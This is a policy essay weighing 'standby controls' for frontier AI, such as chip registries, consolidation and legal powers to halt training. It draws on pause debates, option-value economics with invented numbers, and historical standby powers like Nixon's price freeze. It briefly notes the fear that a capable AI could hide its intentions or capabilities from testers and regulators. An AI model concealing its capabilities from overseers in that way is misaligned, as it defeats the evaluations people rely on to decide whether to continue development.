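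Some advocates of an immediate pause go further and argue that "maybe pause later" is an incoherent position. They say transparency rules and outside audits are meant to find out whether a system is too dangerous. If an audit finds that it is, somebody has to be able to stop the work, and a plan that ends with the audit doesn't provide for that.

This is a good objection to plans that rely only on transparency, but standby controls answer it by supplying the missing step. The argument counts against standby controls too only if there is already enough evidence to justify stopping, or if the controls take so long to work that any later decision would come too late. People in this camp usually believe both. They also expect the controls to change minds, since many people who dislike AI have given up on stopping it because they think nobody can. Others call this effect momentum and consider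 it a danger, but these advocates see it as a reason to build the controls.

### A pause that does not end

Those who fear a halt mostly agree that one could happen, but they worry that it would never end. The economist Robin Hanson holds that efforts to pause big changes have "typically just blocked change indefinitely." A reader of his blog wondered which changes he had in mind, and the record is more mixed than he suggests.

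Biologists voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines the next year. The US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous from 2014 to 2017. Other restrictions have lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months, but they never reopened, and the country shut its last reactor in 2023. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958, and although the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, a treaty banned tests above ground two years later. Many countries ban human cloning and show no sign of lifting the bans.

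These cases show that both outcomes happen, but not how often. Germany is also a weaker example than it looks, because its moratorium revived an old policy. The country had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures.

The two biology pauses ended once officials and scientists had agreed on rules for doing the work safely. There may be no equivalent rules for AI. One of the main fears is that a capable system would hide its intentions even under close examination, and no existing test could rule that out. A regulator who demanded proof of safety might therefore wait decades. The conditions MIRI and PauseAI set for lifting a halt do little to ease the fear of such a long halt, since both depend on a consensus about alignment that nobody knows how to reach.

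A long pause could also become harder to end over time. If chips and training methods kept improving while large training runs were banned, lifting the ban would release several years of progress at once. That jump would grow with each year of the pause, which would strengthen the case for extending it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes two other ways a temporary pause could become permanent. People may plan to go ahead but lose their nerve each time the date arrives. Or each new generation of officials may be neither very old nor very sick while in charge, so that waiting always suits them personally. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, because somebody impatient would go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

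Weak standby controls would let developers escape a halt, but controls strong enough to stop everyone would also remove the competition that might otherwise end it. An expiry date written into law would help, but PauseAI rejects a fixed length, and MIRI's draft would end the halt when certain conditions are met.

### Controls that have to grow

Another fear is that a halt would cover more and more people over time. Regulators often widen their reach even when a technology doesn't change, and as the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls, more companies and countries can afford it. At the tenfold yearly improvement that the Institute for Progress considers possible, a halt on models that take 10,000 chips to train today would at first affect a handful of companies, but within three years it would affect anyone who owned a couple of servers. Officials might then have to monitor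 ordinary computer chips as well, and they would struggle to define AI without including other useful software.

MIRI's plan to restrict research would slow the fall in costs, but it would also extend the controls from hardware to what people may study and publish.

The argument is much stronger against a long halt than against controls that stay on standby. If a registry is meant to cover only the largest developers, officials can raise its threshold as the frontier advances and drop smaller owners from the list. During a halt, the frontier stays still while everyone else catches up, so officials have to watch a growing number of people. The argument therefore counts against a registry only if the registry makes a long halt likely.

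### The machinery as a danger in itself

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Enforcing a pause could require a "strong control apparatus" that tilts the future toward totalitarianism. A pause that exempts national security could move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less public scrutiny. A pause that came too early might look pointless afterward and make people less willing to stop when it mattered.

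Bostrom regards some kinds of pause as safer than others. He finds it most attractive for the leading company to slow down by itself and use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no enforcement agency, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government brings more danger of bureaucracy and abuse. An international ban might avoid some of the military danger, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. He also expects a government moratorium to last too long more often if it grows out of a broad movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

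In a more alarming version of this argument, the controls themselves could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Whoever controlled the world's AI chips would have enormous power, and a government that was already weakening its democracy could use it to stay in office permanently. Advocates of slowing down often leave out this danger when they weigh a serious risk of extinction against a delay that hardly matters on the scale of human history. On this view, permanent dictatorship belongs in the same category as extinction, and severe controls might add more risk than they remove.

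Pause advocates reply that the world controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without having become a tyranny. The comparison with uranium is flawed because hospitals, banks and film studios use AI chips directly. Uranium in bulk is useful for little besides bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor reactors and ignore the people who use the power. No one has found a reliable way to detect only the dangerous uses of chips without compromising other users' privacy. The objection is strongest against monitoring what chips do or shutting them off remotely. People who make it can still accept export controls and rules that require sellers to identify their customers.

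Barnett and Scher of MIRI acknowledge that an Off Switch would carry some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they hope to reduce through careful design and enforcement by several countries. They also rate four possible futures by the risk that the world gets locked into harmful arrangements. They give a "mid" to the future they favor, which includes the Off Switch, and the same rating to leaving AI companies mostly alone. A race by the US government to build superintelligence first gets a "high." These ratings are judgments, not calculations, but they imply that the Off Switch's advantage over light regulation is in reducing the danger from AI itself, not the risk of lock-in.

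David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, is more worried about losing to China. In July 2026, shortly before the employees' letter, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American ones in some coding tests. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, Sacks blamed American policy for "tying itself in knots" and warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear," and against companies seeking regulatory capture, a charge more about competition than pausing.

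He was criticizing bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. A chip registry would neither ban data centers nor require approval for models. His argument applies more directly to a legal power to order a halt. If the United States were the only country able to use such a power, each use would give Chinese companies time to catch up, and American officials cannot recall a Chinese model once its maker has published it for anyone to download.

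Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also fear that politics might not deliver the kind of pause they want. A coalition angry about jobs, electricity bills and data centers could settle for a ban inside the United States that did nothing about foreign developers or companies' internal use of their most capable models. Others answer that the anti-AI movement is growing whether or not safety advocates join it, and that the advocates can improve its demands. Sanders's proposed moratorium, for instance, includes a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws.

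### Whose intentions count

Supporters of the option resent being grouped with people who want a halt now. thezvi complained that opponents of the letter began by ignoring its distinction between preparing and acting. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause." Ball has since said that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progressing much faster than it does today.

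A registry's effects depend on the law around it, not on who lobbied for it, so the fact that some of its backers want a halt does not prove that it will produce one. Their wishes would matter more later, when officials had to decide how to interpret an ambiguous warning. People who had wanted a halt for years would be involved in that decision, and nobody could still argue that a halt was impossible to enforce.

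Hanson's critics also reply that pause advocates already admit the dangers he describes. This is largely true. PauseAI discusses how a pause could fail, MIRI acknowledges the risk of abuse, and thezvi grants that there are reasons to worry about giving any group the means to steer AI development. But admitting a danger doesn't reduce it, so it is more useful to compare the safeguards each advocate offers, and they offer the least against the danger of permanence.

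The opponents also haven't shown that a registry makes a halt more likely. Bostrom lists effects of a pause or of campaigning for one, and Sacks was attacking rules that would restrict companies directly. MIRI assumes that the Off Switch will lead to a Halt because it hopes to persuade governments along the way. Whether being ready to halt leads governments to halt is an empirical question that neither camp has settled by argument.

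### Where the two camps part

Those who want a pause and those who fear one both deny that the controls are neutral, but they reach opposite conclusions about them. The first reason is that they disagree about how likely frontier AI is to be dangerous enough to justify a halt. If that danger is almost certain, an unjustified halt is unlikely and momentum toward a pause is welcome, but if the danger is unlikely, most of the halts that the controls make possible would be mistakes.

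They also disagree about what would be lost by waiting. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat other risks. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure aging and most disease. Suppose people now alive can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence, and 1,400 more if it is built and doesn't kill everyone. Building it now would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

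The gap between 10 and 97 percent comes mostly from the choice of comparison. Scher and colleagues compare superintelligence with a world that carries on, while Bostrom compares it with one in which everybody now living dies anyway. He counts only the interests of existing people in this paper, and notes that his earlier work, which included future generations, could justify very long delays.

His model also allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. On the same figures, people have roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in a given year, so a year's delay must improve safety enough to offset that. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, it must fall to about 2.6 percent over the year. If the risk is 20 percent, a fall to 18 percent is enough, and at 90 percent, it need only fall by a fraction of a percentage point. So even someone who cares only about people now alive should wait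 if they share MIRI's estimate of the danger, provided that waiting reduces the risk. If the risk is very high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to build superintelligence.

For many of the values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly until such a system is nearly ready, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. A leading company could do this alone if its lead were long enough, but Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. He therefore sketches a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle. The inspectors would need a list of where those data centers are. Someone who accepted all of Bostrom's warnings about a permanent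 ban could still want that list drawn up in advance, and would have good reason to resist a 16-chip limit or a halt with no end date.

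## When an option to halt is worth having, worked through with numbers

Supporters who call standby controls an option are using an idea that economists made precise in the 1970s, which is that keeping a choice open is always worth something under certain conditions. Governments often fail to meet those conditions, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter.

### A valley and a factory

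*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about decisions to develop land when nobody yet knows what the damage will cost. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, in which an owner chooses between preservation and development in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner finds out what each use is worth before the second choice.

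Suppose a valley will be worth 6 in the second period if it is developed. If it is still wild, it will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, so 5 on average. An owner who had to settle the matter today would choose development and get 6. An owner who waits can keep the valley wild if that turns out to be worth 10 and otherwise develop it for 6, which averages 8. The extra 2 is the option value:

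option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because an owner who sees the outcome before choosing can do at least as well as one who chooses without seeing it. It is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting that would change the choice.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and would earn 100 this year. From next year it would earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now yields an average profit of 100. A firm that waits a year and builds only if earnings rise has an even chance of making 650, which is worth about 295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable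 on average.

Fisher treats the two option values as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. Arrow, Fisher and Henry measure what learning is worth if the owner preserves the land, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from preserving it. The two differ when waiting means giving up earnings. If developing the valley at once would earn an extra 1.5 in the first period, learning is still worth 2, but waiting is only 0.5 better. If it would earn an extra 3, the owner should develop immediately, even though learning is still worth 2. So supporters need to show that the option to halt is worth more than what is given up to keep it, not only that it has value.

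In both models, people should be slow to take a step they can't undo. Supporters of standby controls think that step is letting frontier development run ahead while nobody can stop it. Opponents think it is building the controls, which would make the controls like the factory.

An example in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) helps explain why both readings are possible. A firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterward. The prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy less machinery or more, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. It might buy more because machinery would let it take advantage of a high price. Similarly, money spent on a chip registry may be wasted, but without the registry a government might learn of a danger and be unable to respond.

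### What the result assumes

The standard result depends on four conditions that are easy to overlook when the owner is a single person with a valley:

- The holder of the option decides whether to use it, and wants the same things at both dates.
- Holding the option does not raise the chance of using it by mistake.
- Upkeep is the only cost.
- Nobody else can use the option.

The first condition can fail after an election, because the officials who build standby controls may not be the ones who decide on a halt, and their successors may want something else. In the valley example, a successor who always chose wrongly would develop the land for 6 when preserving it was worth 10, and preserve it when that was worth 0. The average is 3, so the original owner would have done better to develop at once and take the 6. So an option can have negative value to the people who create it if they badly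 misjudge who will inherit it.

The second condition holds for someone who owns an option to buy shares, because owning the option doesn't make a bad purchase look good. Standby controls would fail this condition if they created momentum toward a pause, and the record of other standby powers can help show how often that happens.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) relies heavily on the third condition. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate AI lightly for now while building up expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They expect this to place "negligible burdens" on AI companies, so the main cost would be public money, and they would spend almost unlimited amounts of it. They argue that a 5 percent chance of making the transition to advanced AI go better would justify the spending many times over, even with a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted.

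The worst outcome in that calculation is waste. That assumption is reasonable for hiring experts, but much less so for consolidation, which imposes immediate costs on chip owners. Winter and Bullock object to detailed early rules partly because regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect," but a standby agency could be just as sticky.

The fourth condition holds for an investor's share option, because no one else can exercise it. It can fail for compute controls. A thief could steal the keys to a chip switch, and anyone who can read the registry of chip owners could use it, including another part of the government with a purpose its designers never intended.

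The result also assumes that the government would learn of any danger in time to act. If a dangerous AI system could hide its capabilities, a government might hold the option for years and never see a reason to use it. If the first clear evidence of danger were the catastrophe itself, the option would be worthless, however well maintained.

### Options that weaken their holder

Having another choice can also leave someone worse off when other people know about it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate." Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but has made a binding bet to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller knows he will refuse it. The buyer gets the house for $16,000 because he gave up the choice to pay more.

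Governments can do something similar. A president who is free to accept any trade deal may make concessions because the other side expects them, but one bound by an act of Congress can hold firm, as long as Congress clearly won't meet in time to change the law. Schelling's other examples include time locks on bank vaults, which make it pointless to threaten the manager, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a recorded grade, which made it pointless to plead with them.

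A president without the means to halt AI development can tell a frightened public that a halt would take years to arrange. If the controls are already in place, the president has to refuse openly and will take the blame if an accident follows. Companies that have fallen behind could press for a halt to stop the leaders, and a foreign government could demand one in exchange for something unrelated to AI. Schelling points out that negotiators are harder to pressure about a subject they have no authority to discuss.

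The same power would help a president who wanted an agreement with China, because a government that can't stop its own companies can't credibly promise that they will stop. Whether the option strengthens or weakens its holder therefore depends on who is asking for the halt and what they offer in return. Schelling's example of a time lock, which eventually opens, also suggests a compromise. A limit that a president could not waive under pressure might preserve the option while leaving others less reason to apply pressure, if such a limit can be made to hold.

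### Irreversible harm and irreversible agencies

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines a problem in climate economics in which both acting and waiting may be impossible to undo. A society that expects to learn more about climate change might cut emissions now, in case the damage is permanent, or put off buying pollution-control equipment, in case it turns out to be unnecessary.

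Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) says these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions." Pindyck reports Kolstad's finding that if society can recover the full cost of its controls, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first. If part of the cost is sunk (unrecoverable), uncertainty can push the decision either way.

Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. In it, a government can end emissions permanently, at a cost it can't recover, while the harm from each unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a level of harm at which the government should act. Pindyck multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the interest rate, the trend in the harm and how much the harm fluctuates. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no trend and yearly swings of around 20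 percent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the ordinary level. With swings of 40 percent, it should wait until the harm is nearly four times the ordinary level.

Those multiples would be a poor guide to standby controls. In the model, the harm changes gradually and the policy works as soon as the government adopts it. But AI capabilities might jump, and supporters of the controls argue that an international halt would take years to prepare. A government that waited until the danger was twice the usual threshold could lack the means to carry out a halt.

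But standby controls also involve sunk costs. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of an investment that owners can't readily convert to another use. An inspectorate trained to monitor AI chips would be similarly specialized, and its staff would have reasons to argue for keeping it. *AI pause will likely backfire* stresses the danger that enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. If it did, the controls could be as irreversible as the harm they are meant to prevent.

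A government gains little by waiting to build a registry, which has low sunk costs and gets harder to build with delay. Consolidation is harder to undo, so there is more to gain from learning first. This favors starting with the registry, unless consolidation would take too long to finish after signs of danger appear. The same reasoning favors controls that expire, if Kolstad's climate work carries over. Pindyck notes that temporary emission cuts did better than permanent ones in another of Kolstad's papers.

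### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that frontier AI will become dangerous enough to need a halt. A successful halt would then be worth 100, in arbitrary units. A halt would have a 10 percent chance of success without standby controls and a 50 percent chance with them. Success means that a government orders the halt in time and that the halt works. Building and maintaining the controls costs 0.5.

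The gain is 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.10) × 100 = 2.0. After upkeep, the controls are worth 1.5.

The controls are worth building only because the government may later find out that the danger is real. Suppose an unneeded halt costs 20, and a government with the controls has to decide today whether to halt, knowing only that the chance of danger is 5 percent. The average benefit of halting would be 0.05 × 0.50 × 100 = 2.5, and the average cost would be 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the government should not halt.

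Now suppose the controls also create momentum, raising the chance of a halt when none is needed by 4 percentage points. This adds an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.76, which reduces the controls' net value from 1.5 to 0.74. They would break even if that chance rose by about 7.9 points, since 0.95 × 0.079 × 20 is about 1.5.

A 5 percent chance that somebody misuses the controls, causing a loss of 15, lowers the total by another 0.75, to −0.01. Together, these assumptions cancel the whole benefit, though none of them is extreme.

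Momentum could also help, by leading a government to act when the danger is real. Suppose that without the controls a government would order a halt in half of the dangerous cases, and one halt in five would work, giving the 10 percent chance of success. With the controls, it would order a halt in five in eight of those cases, and four halts in five would work, giving a 50 percent chance. If a safeguard removed all the momentum, four halts in five would still work, but the government would order one in only half of the dangerous cases, so the chance of success would be 40 percent. The controls would then be worth 1.0 before any misuse, which is more than 0.74 but less than the 1.5 that a supporter might have expected from removing momentum.

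### What the invented numbers leave open

The harm from an unneeded halt depends mostly on how long it lasts. Carlsmith bases his estimate of the harm from delaying safe superintelligence partly on the share of people who die each year, about 0.75 percent. In a separate illustration of a race between two countries, he supposes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if the safer country rushes ahead alone and 10 percent if both go slowly. A joint slowdown would then cut the risk by 40 percentage points, while a mistaken ten-year halt would do 7.5 points of harm. At that ratio, a harm of 20 against a benefit of 100 corresponds to an unneeded halt of roughly ten years. A one-year mistake would do about 2 of harm, and the 4-point rise in unneeded halts would then barely matter.

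This comparison counts only deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. It leaves out economic losses and any advantage rivals gain, so a short halt could do much more harm than it shows. The risk that a halt becomes permanent matters even more. If a quarter of unneeded halts never ended, and each of those did 100 in harm, the average harm would rise from 20 to 40, and a 4-point rise in unneeded halts would use up the entire 1.5. Someone who fears a permanent pause can therefore reject the controls even if they expect few mistaken halts.

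The value of 100 is just as uncertain, because it depends on what other countries do. In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if the competitor does, so a country that stopped alone would make things worse. An option that can stop only American companies may therefore be worth far less than 100, or even less than zero, unless it helps bring about a joint halt.

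The controls are also worth less if a halt is more likely to work without them. If an improvised halt had a 30 percent chance of working instead of 10 percent, the controls would add only 20 points. They would be worth 0.5 after upkeep, and the loss from momentum would lower that to −0.26. The example's numbers therefore fit an international halt better than a blunt domestic one, which may already be possible without the controls.

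### Why estimates of the danger divide people

People who disagree only about how likely a halt is to be needed can reach opposite conclusions. The table varies that likelihood and keeps the other invented numbers fixed.

| Chance a halt is needed | Value after upkeep | After unneeded halts | After misuse as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | −0.10 | −0.89 | −1.64 |
| 2% | 0.30 | −0.48 | −1.23 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
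| 10% | 3.50 | 2.78 | 2.03 |
| 20% | 7.50 | 6.86 | 6.11 |
| 50% | 19.50 | 19.10 | 18.35 |

If upkeep is the only cost, the controls are worth having when the chance that a halt will be needed is above 1.25 percent. Momentum raises that threshold to about 3.2 percent, and misuse raises it to about 5 percent. Nate Soares cited a range of 2–20 percent for the chance that AI destroys civilization. That isn't quite the chance that a halt will be needed, but if it were, experts whose estimates fall within that range would disagree about whether to build the controls.

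The estimate of danger also determines how much momentum a person should tolerate. At 2 percent, a rise of about 1.5 points in the chance of an unneeded halt makes the controls not worth having, even if nobody misuses them. At 10 percent, it takes a rise of about 19 points. Above about 34 percent, no rise is large enough, because even if a halt were certain when there was no danger, the expected harm would be smaller than the controls' benefit. People who share MIRI's estimates have little reason to study momentum closely unless they put the harm of an unneeded halt far above 20.

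Evidence about other regulations won't settle how dangerous frontier AI is, but it can help estimate the other quantities. For someone who starts at 5 percent, the most useful thing to learn is whether standby powers raise the chance of an unneeded halt by closer to 1 percentage point or 8. It would also help to know how long such halts last and to have a closer estimate of the chance of misuse, because after subtracting the loss from momentum, a 4.9 percent chance of misuse is enough to reduce the option's value to zero.

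The example leaves out harm to competition, which would not depend on a halt. A loss of 1.5 from this harm would cancel the option's value even without momentum or misuse.

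## Whether being ready to halt makes a halt more likely

In the invented example, standby controls lost their value once they raised the chance of an unneeded halt by about 8 percentage points. Nobody has measured that effect for AI, because no government has built the controls. The evidence consists of arguments about how having a power leads people to use it, the history of older standby powers, and the events of 2026, when some people in the AI industry who had asked for the means to slow down began asking for a slowdown.

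### How a register makes the next step cheaper

The most careful work on this question, *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003), uses guns as its leading example. It describes six ways that gun registration might lead to confiscation. For example, registration might change how people think about gun ownership, or discourage so many people from buying guns that the remaining owners lose political influence. Volokh finds only two of the six fairly plausible, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about whether confiscation is right. The first is that police can search only the homes of registered owners, which costs less and angers fewer people than searching every home. The second is that the register may give police legal grounds for a search warrant.

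He illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary vote on street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want only simple cameras whose recordings police soon erase, and 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. In each of the two groups that like cameras, 30 percent would vote no because of the cost. A proposal for the full system gets 42 percent and fails, but one for simple cameras gets 56 percent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection and 60 percent vote to add face recognition, so the people who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

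Consolidation is the standby control most like the cameras. Moving chips to declared sites is expensive and disruptive, but once owners have moved them, a halt requires little more than an order.

A gun register helps officials find guns scattered among millions of homes. A chip registry would help less with a halt at the leading companies, because frontier AI runs in a few dozen large buildings that officials can already find. It would do more to make a broad halt easier, because officials would otherwise struggle to locate the universities and smaller companies that own chips.

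Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it. American owners of machine guns have had to register them with the federal government since 1934. When Congress barred civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns in 1986, it let owners keep the ones they had already registered. A chip registry could similarly lead to a limit on new chips without stopping work on existing ones.

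Volokh also defends being suspicious of a small proposal because of who supports it. The founder of the group that became Handgun Control, Inc. openly called registration a preliminary step to prohibition. MIRI is just as open about wanting its Off Switch to lead to a Halt. MIRI's support indicates who will argue for the next step, though it doesn't change what a registry does when it opens.

One political victory can also make the next one easier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes* recounts that in 1991, after the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill to restrict handgun sales, Representative Charles Schumer announced that the gun lobby's stranglehold on Congress was broken. The bill became law in 1993, and Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons the next year. But Congress let that ban lapse in 2004, and the Supreme Court ruled out confiscation in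 2008, according to the same blog's *Slippery Slope June*.

### Why a careful official would also halt sooner

Even without momentum, standby controls would change how a careful official should respond to evidence. In the invented example, a successful halt is worth 100 if AI is dangerous, and an unneeded halt costs 20. Without the controls, one halt in five works. An official who puts the chance of danger at p, and ignores the cost of halts that fail, should order one when

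0.2 × 100 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

Without the controls, the official should order a halt only if the chance of danger is above 50 percent. With them, four halts in five work instead of one in five, so the official should order a halt whenever the chance of danger is above 20 percent.

The controls would therefore lead to extra halts when the official's estimate was between 20 and 50 percent. If those estimates were accurate, between half and four-fifths of these halts would be unneeded. The extra halts would still be worth ordering on these numbers, just as it is worth leaving a building for a fire alarm that is probably false.

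People who call the controls neutral therefore can't promise that P(H | not D), the probability of a halt when the danger is not real, will stay the same, even if every official behaves perfectly. They can only argue that stopping real dangers justifies the additional mistaken halts. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether officials who ordered a mistaken halt acted on reasonable evidence or gave in to pressure.

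### Agencies, crises and the rush to get in first

People who run a program, and companies that sell to it, often want it to continue. In its account of a symposium on crises and government, the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how partnerships between federal agencies and vaccine makers outlasted the Covid-19 emergency. An inspectorate for AI chips, and the companies that sold it monitoring equipment, would have similar reasons to defend its budget.

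But an agency can want to keep a power without wanting to use it. In 1979, the Federal Reserve Board told the Senate that it saw no reason to repeal a standby law that would let it control lending, but it also argued that other policies would nearly always work better. Chip inspectors might feel the same way, since an unused standby program would keep them employed without making them responsible for a halt.

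Crises can also lead to lasting controls. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. As Econlib summarizes his argument, the government gave up much of its new power after each crisis but never returned to its earlier size, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet effect. The evidence is disputed. Econlib (2014) called Sweden's record ambiguous because whether crises permanently raised government spending there depends on which years one compares. One reader argued that most crises raise spending only temporarily, with the Depression an exception.

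Higgs's argument is more about what remains after a halt than about whether one begins. If he is right, a government that lifted a halt on frontier AI would probably keep some of the inspectors and reporting rules it had added.

A standby power can also encourage the behavior it is meant to restrain. The Credit Control Act of 1969 let the president authorize the Federal Reserve to restrict lending. Schreft, in *Credit Controls* (1990), quotes a White House aide who warned in 1978 that just talking about using the act would lead companies to borrow early, for fear that "the 'window' will close." In February 1980, the treasurer of a Pittsburgh company said he could "smell" controls coming, and he called his bankers to speed up a $50 million credit line.

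Extra borrowing of this kind strengthens the case for controls. An AI company that expected a halt might likewise start its largest training run early. Officials might then take the faster pace as a reason to halt development.

### What makes a halt less likely

A credible means of halting AI development may also make people more willing to race. If officials believe they can stop frontier development at any time, they have less reason to stop it today. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, mocks a version of this belief that he associates with San Francisco, in which companies let AI do a little of its own research and then slow down "at just the right time." Believing that a halt can wait would make one less likely at any given level of danger, and might let the danger grow before anyone acted.

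Industry may also organize against the controls. In September 2026, when AI executives were publicly asking for outside restraint, the New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they call for in public. As Axios reported, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A halt would cost the companies far more than an audit would, so a standby power to order one could unite competing companies in opposition.

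Standby controls could also replace cruder measures. A government that can pause a few training runs may not need to ban data centers. This argument is more about how much harm interventions do than how many there are.

### Four American standby powers

In August 1970, Congress gave President Nixon power over prices, wages and rents through the Economic Stabilization Act. In *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, Nixon (1970) said he was signing only because the same bill renewed laws that defense production needed. He repeated that he did not intend to use the power, and said that if Congress thought controls were necessary, it should make them mandatory. The House had just rejected a mandatory freeze by 270 votes to 11.

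In early 1971, the Treasury secretary told Congress that Nixon was still uninterested in controls but would accept renewing the power to impose them, according to the magazine Financial History (2021). On 15 August 1971, two days short of a year after the signing statement, Nixon froze wages, prices and rents for 90 days. It was the first such order in peacetime (Martorelli, *President Nixon's Wage and Price Controls*, 2021).

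The House vote suggests how a standby power can make action more likely. Hardly any representatives would vote for a freeze themselves, but Congress let the president order one and take responsibility for it. The president also did not need a price-control agency ready in advance. Financial History reports that officials ran the freeze with help from 360 tax offices and 2,019 offices of a farm agency. Among standby controls on AI compute, a legal power to order a halt may therefore do more than a registry to make a halt more likely.

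The freeze was popular, and controls in various forms lasted until the spring of 1974. Nixon (1974), in *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program*, said his administration had wanted to keep mandatory controls on medical care and construction for a time and give the Cost of Living Council a continuing role. Congress let the mandatory controls end but soon approved a new Council on Wage and Price Stability to monitor prices, according to a document in the Ford Library. Alfred Kahn, who chaired that council under President Carter, became one of the administration's main advocates of credit controls. So Higgs's ratchet worked on a small scale, because the price controls left behind an office whose head later argued for using a different standby power.

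Congress passed the Credit Control Act without formal hearings, Nixon called it "unnecessary and undesirable," and it went unused for ten years. When a union leader urged Carter to use it in 1978, Carter replied that credit controls were inefficient, inequitable and costly to administer. By January 1980, consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 18 percent, and Senator Edward Kennedy was challenging Carter for the Democratic nomination, promising mandatory wage and price controls. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman, told the Senate that he opposed using the act. Carter invoked it in March, and Schreft concludes from internal memos that Carter's advisers supported controls on consumer credit for political reasons.

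That winter allows a nearly direct comparison, because Carter had standing authority to impose credit controls but not wage and price controls. In a January poll, 65 percent of adults were willing to have the government limit wage and price increases, but the authority to do so had lapsed in 1974, and a senator threatened to filibuster any new bill. Credit controls had somewhat more support in Congress, mainly, according to Schreft, because Carter could impose them without asking Congress. Nixon had frozen prices when inflation was between 4 and 5 percent, but Carter, who lacked the authority, did not freeze them when it was 18 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Carter disliked wage and price controls, and their failure in the early 1970s had damaged their reputation.

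The episode is mixed evidence on whether an orderly tool replaces a cruder one. Supporters of the 1969 act had said credit controls would make very high interest rates unnecessary, but in 1980 the country had both. But the controls may have given Carter something to offer voters who would otherwise have demanded a price freeze.

The Federal Reserve tried to use the power gently. In an interview excerpted in Kling's *forgotten macroeconomic history*, Volcker recalled that the rule on credit cards applied only to lending above past peaks, and that lending in March was far below them. But people cut up their cards and mailed the pieces to the president, and the economy "fell like a rock." Schreft argues that the program may have deepened the 1980 recession. The Federal Reserve ended the controls in July, and the act lapsed in 1982, though some members of Congress kept trying to restore it. Using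 a power can therefore discredit it, and a halt that officials intended to be mild could do much more harm than they planned if investors and customers misunderstood it.

Draft registration, by contrast, has not been followed by a draft, despite long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. President Carter revived registration in 1980, seven years after the last draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *US to automatically register eligible men for military draft starting in December* (2026). In 2004, the House rejected a bill to restore the draft by 402 votes to 2. The Selective Service System, which keeps the register, may supply names to the military only if both the president and Congress authorize it.

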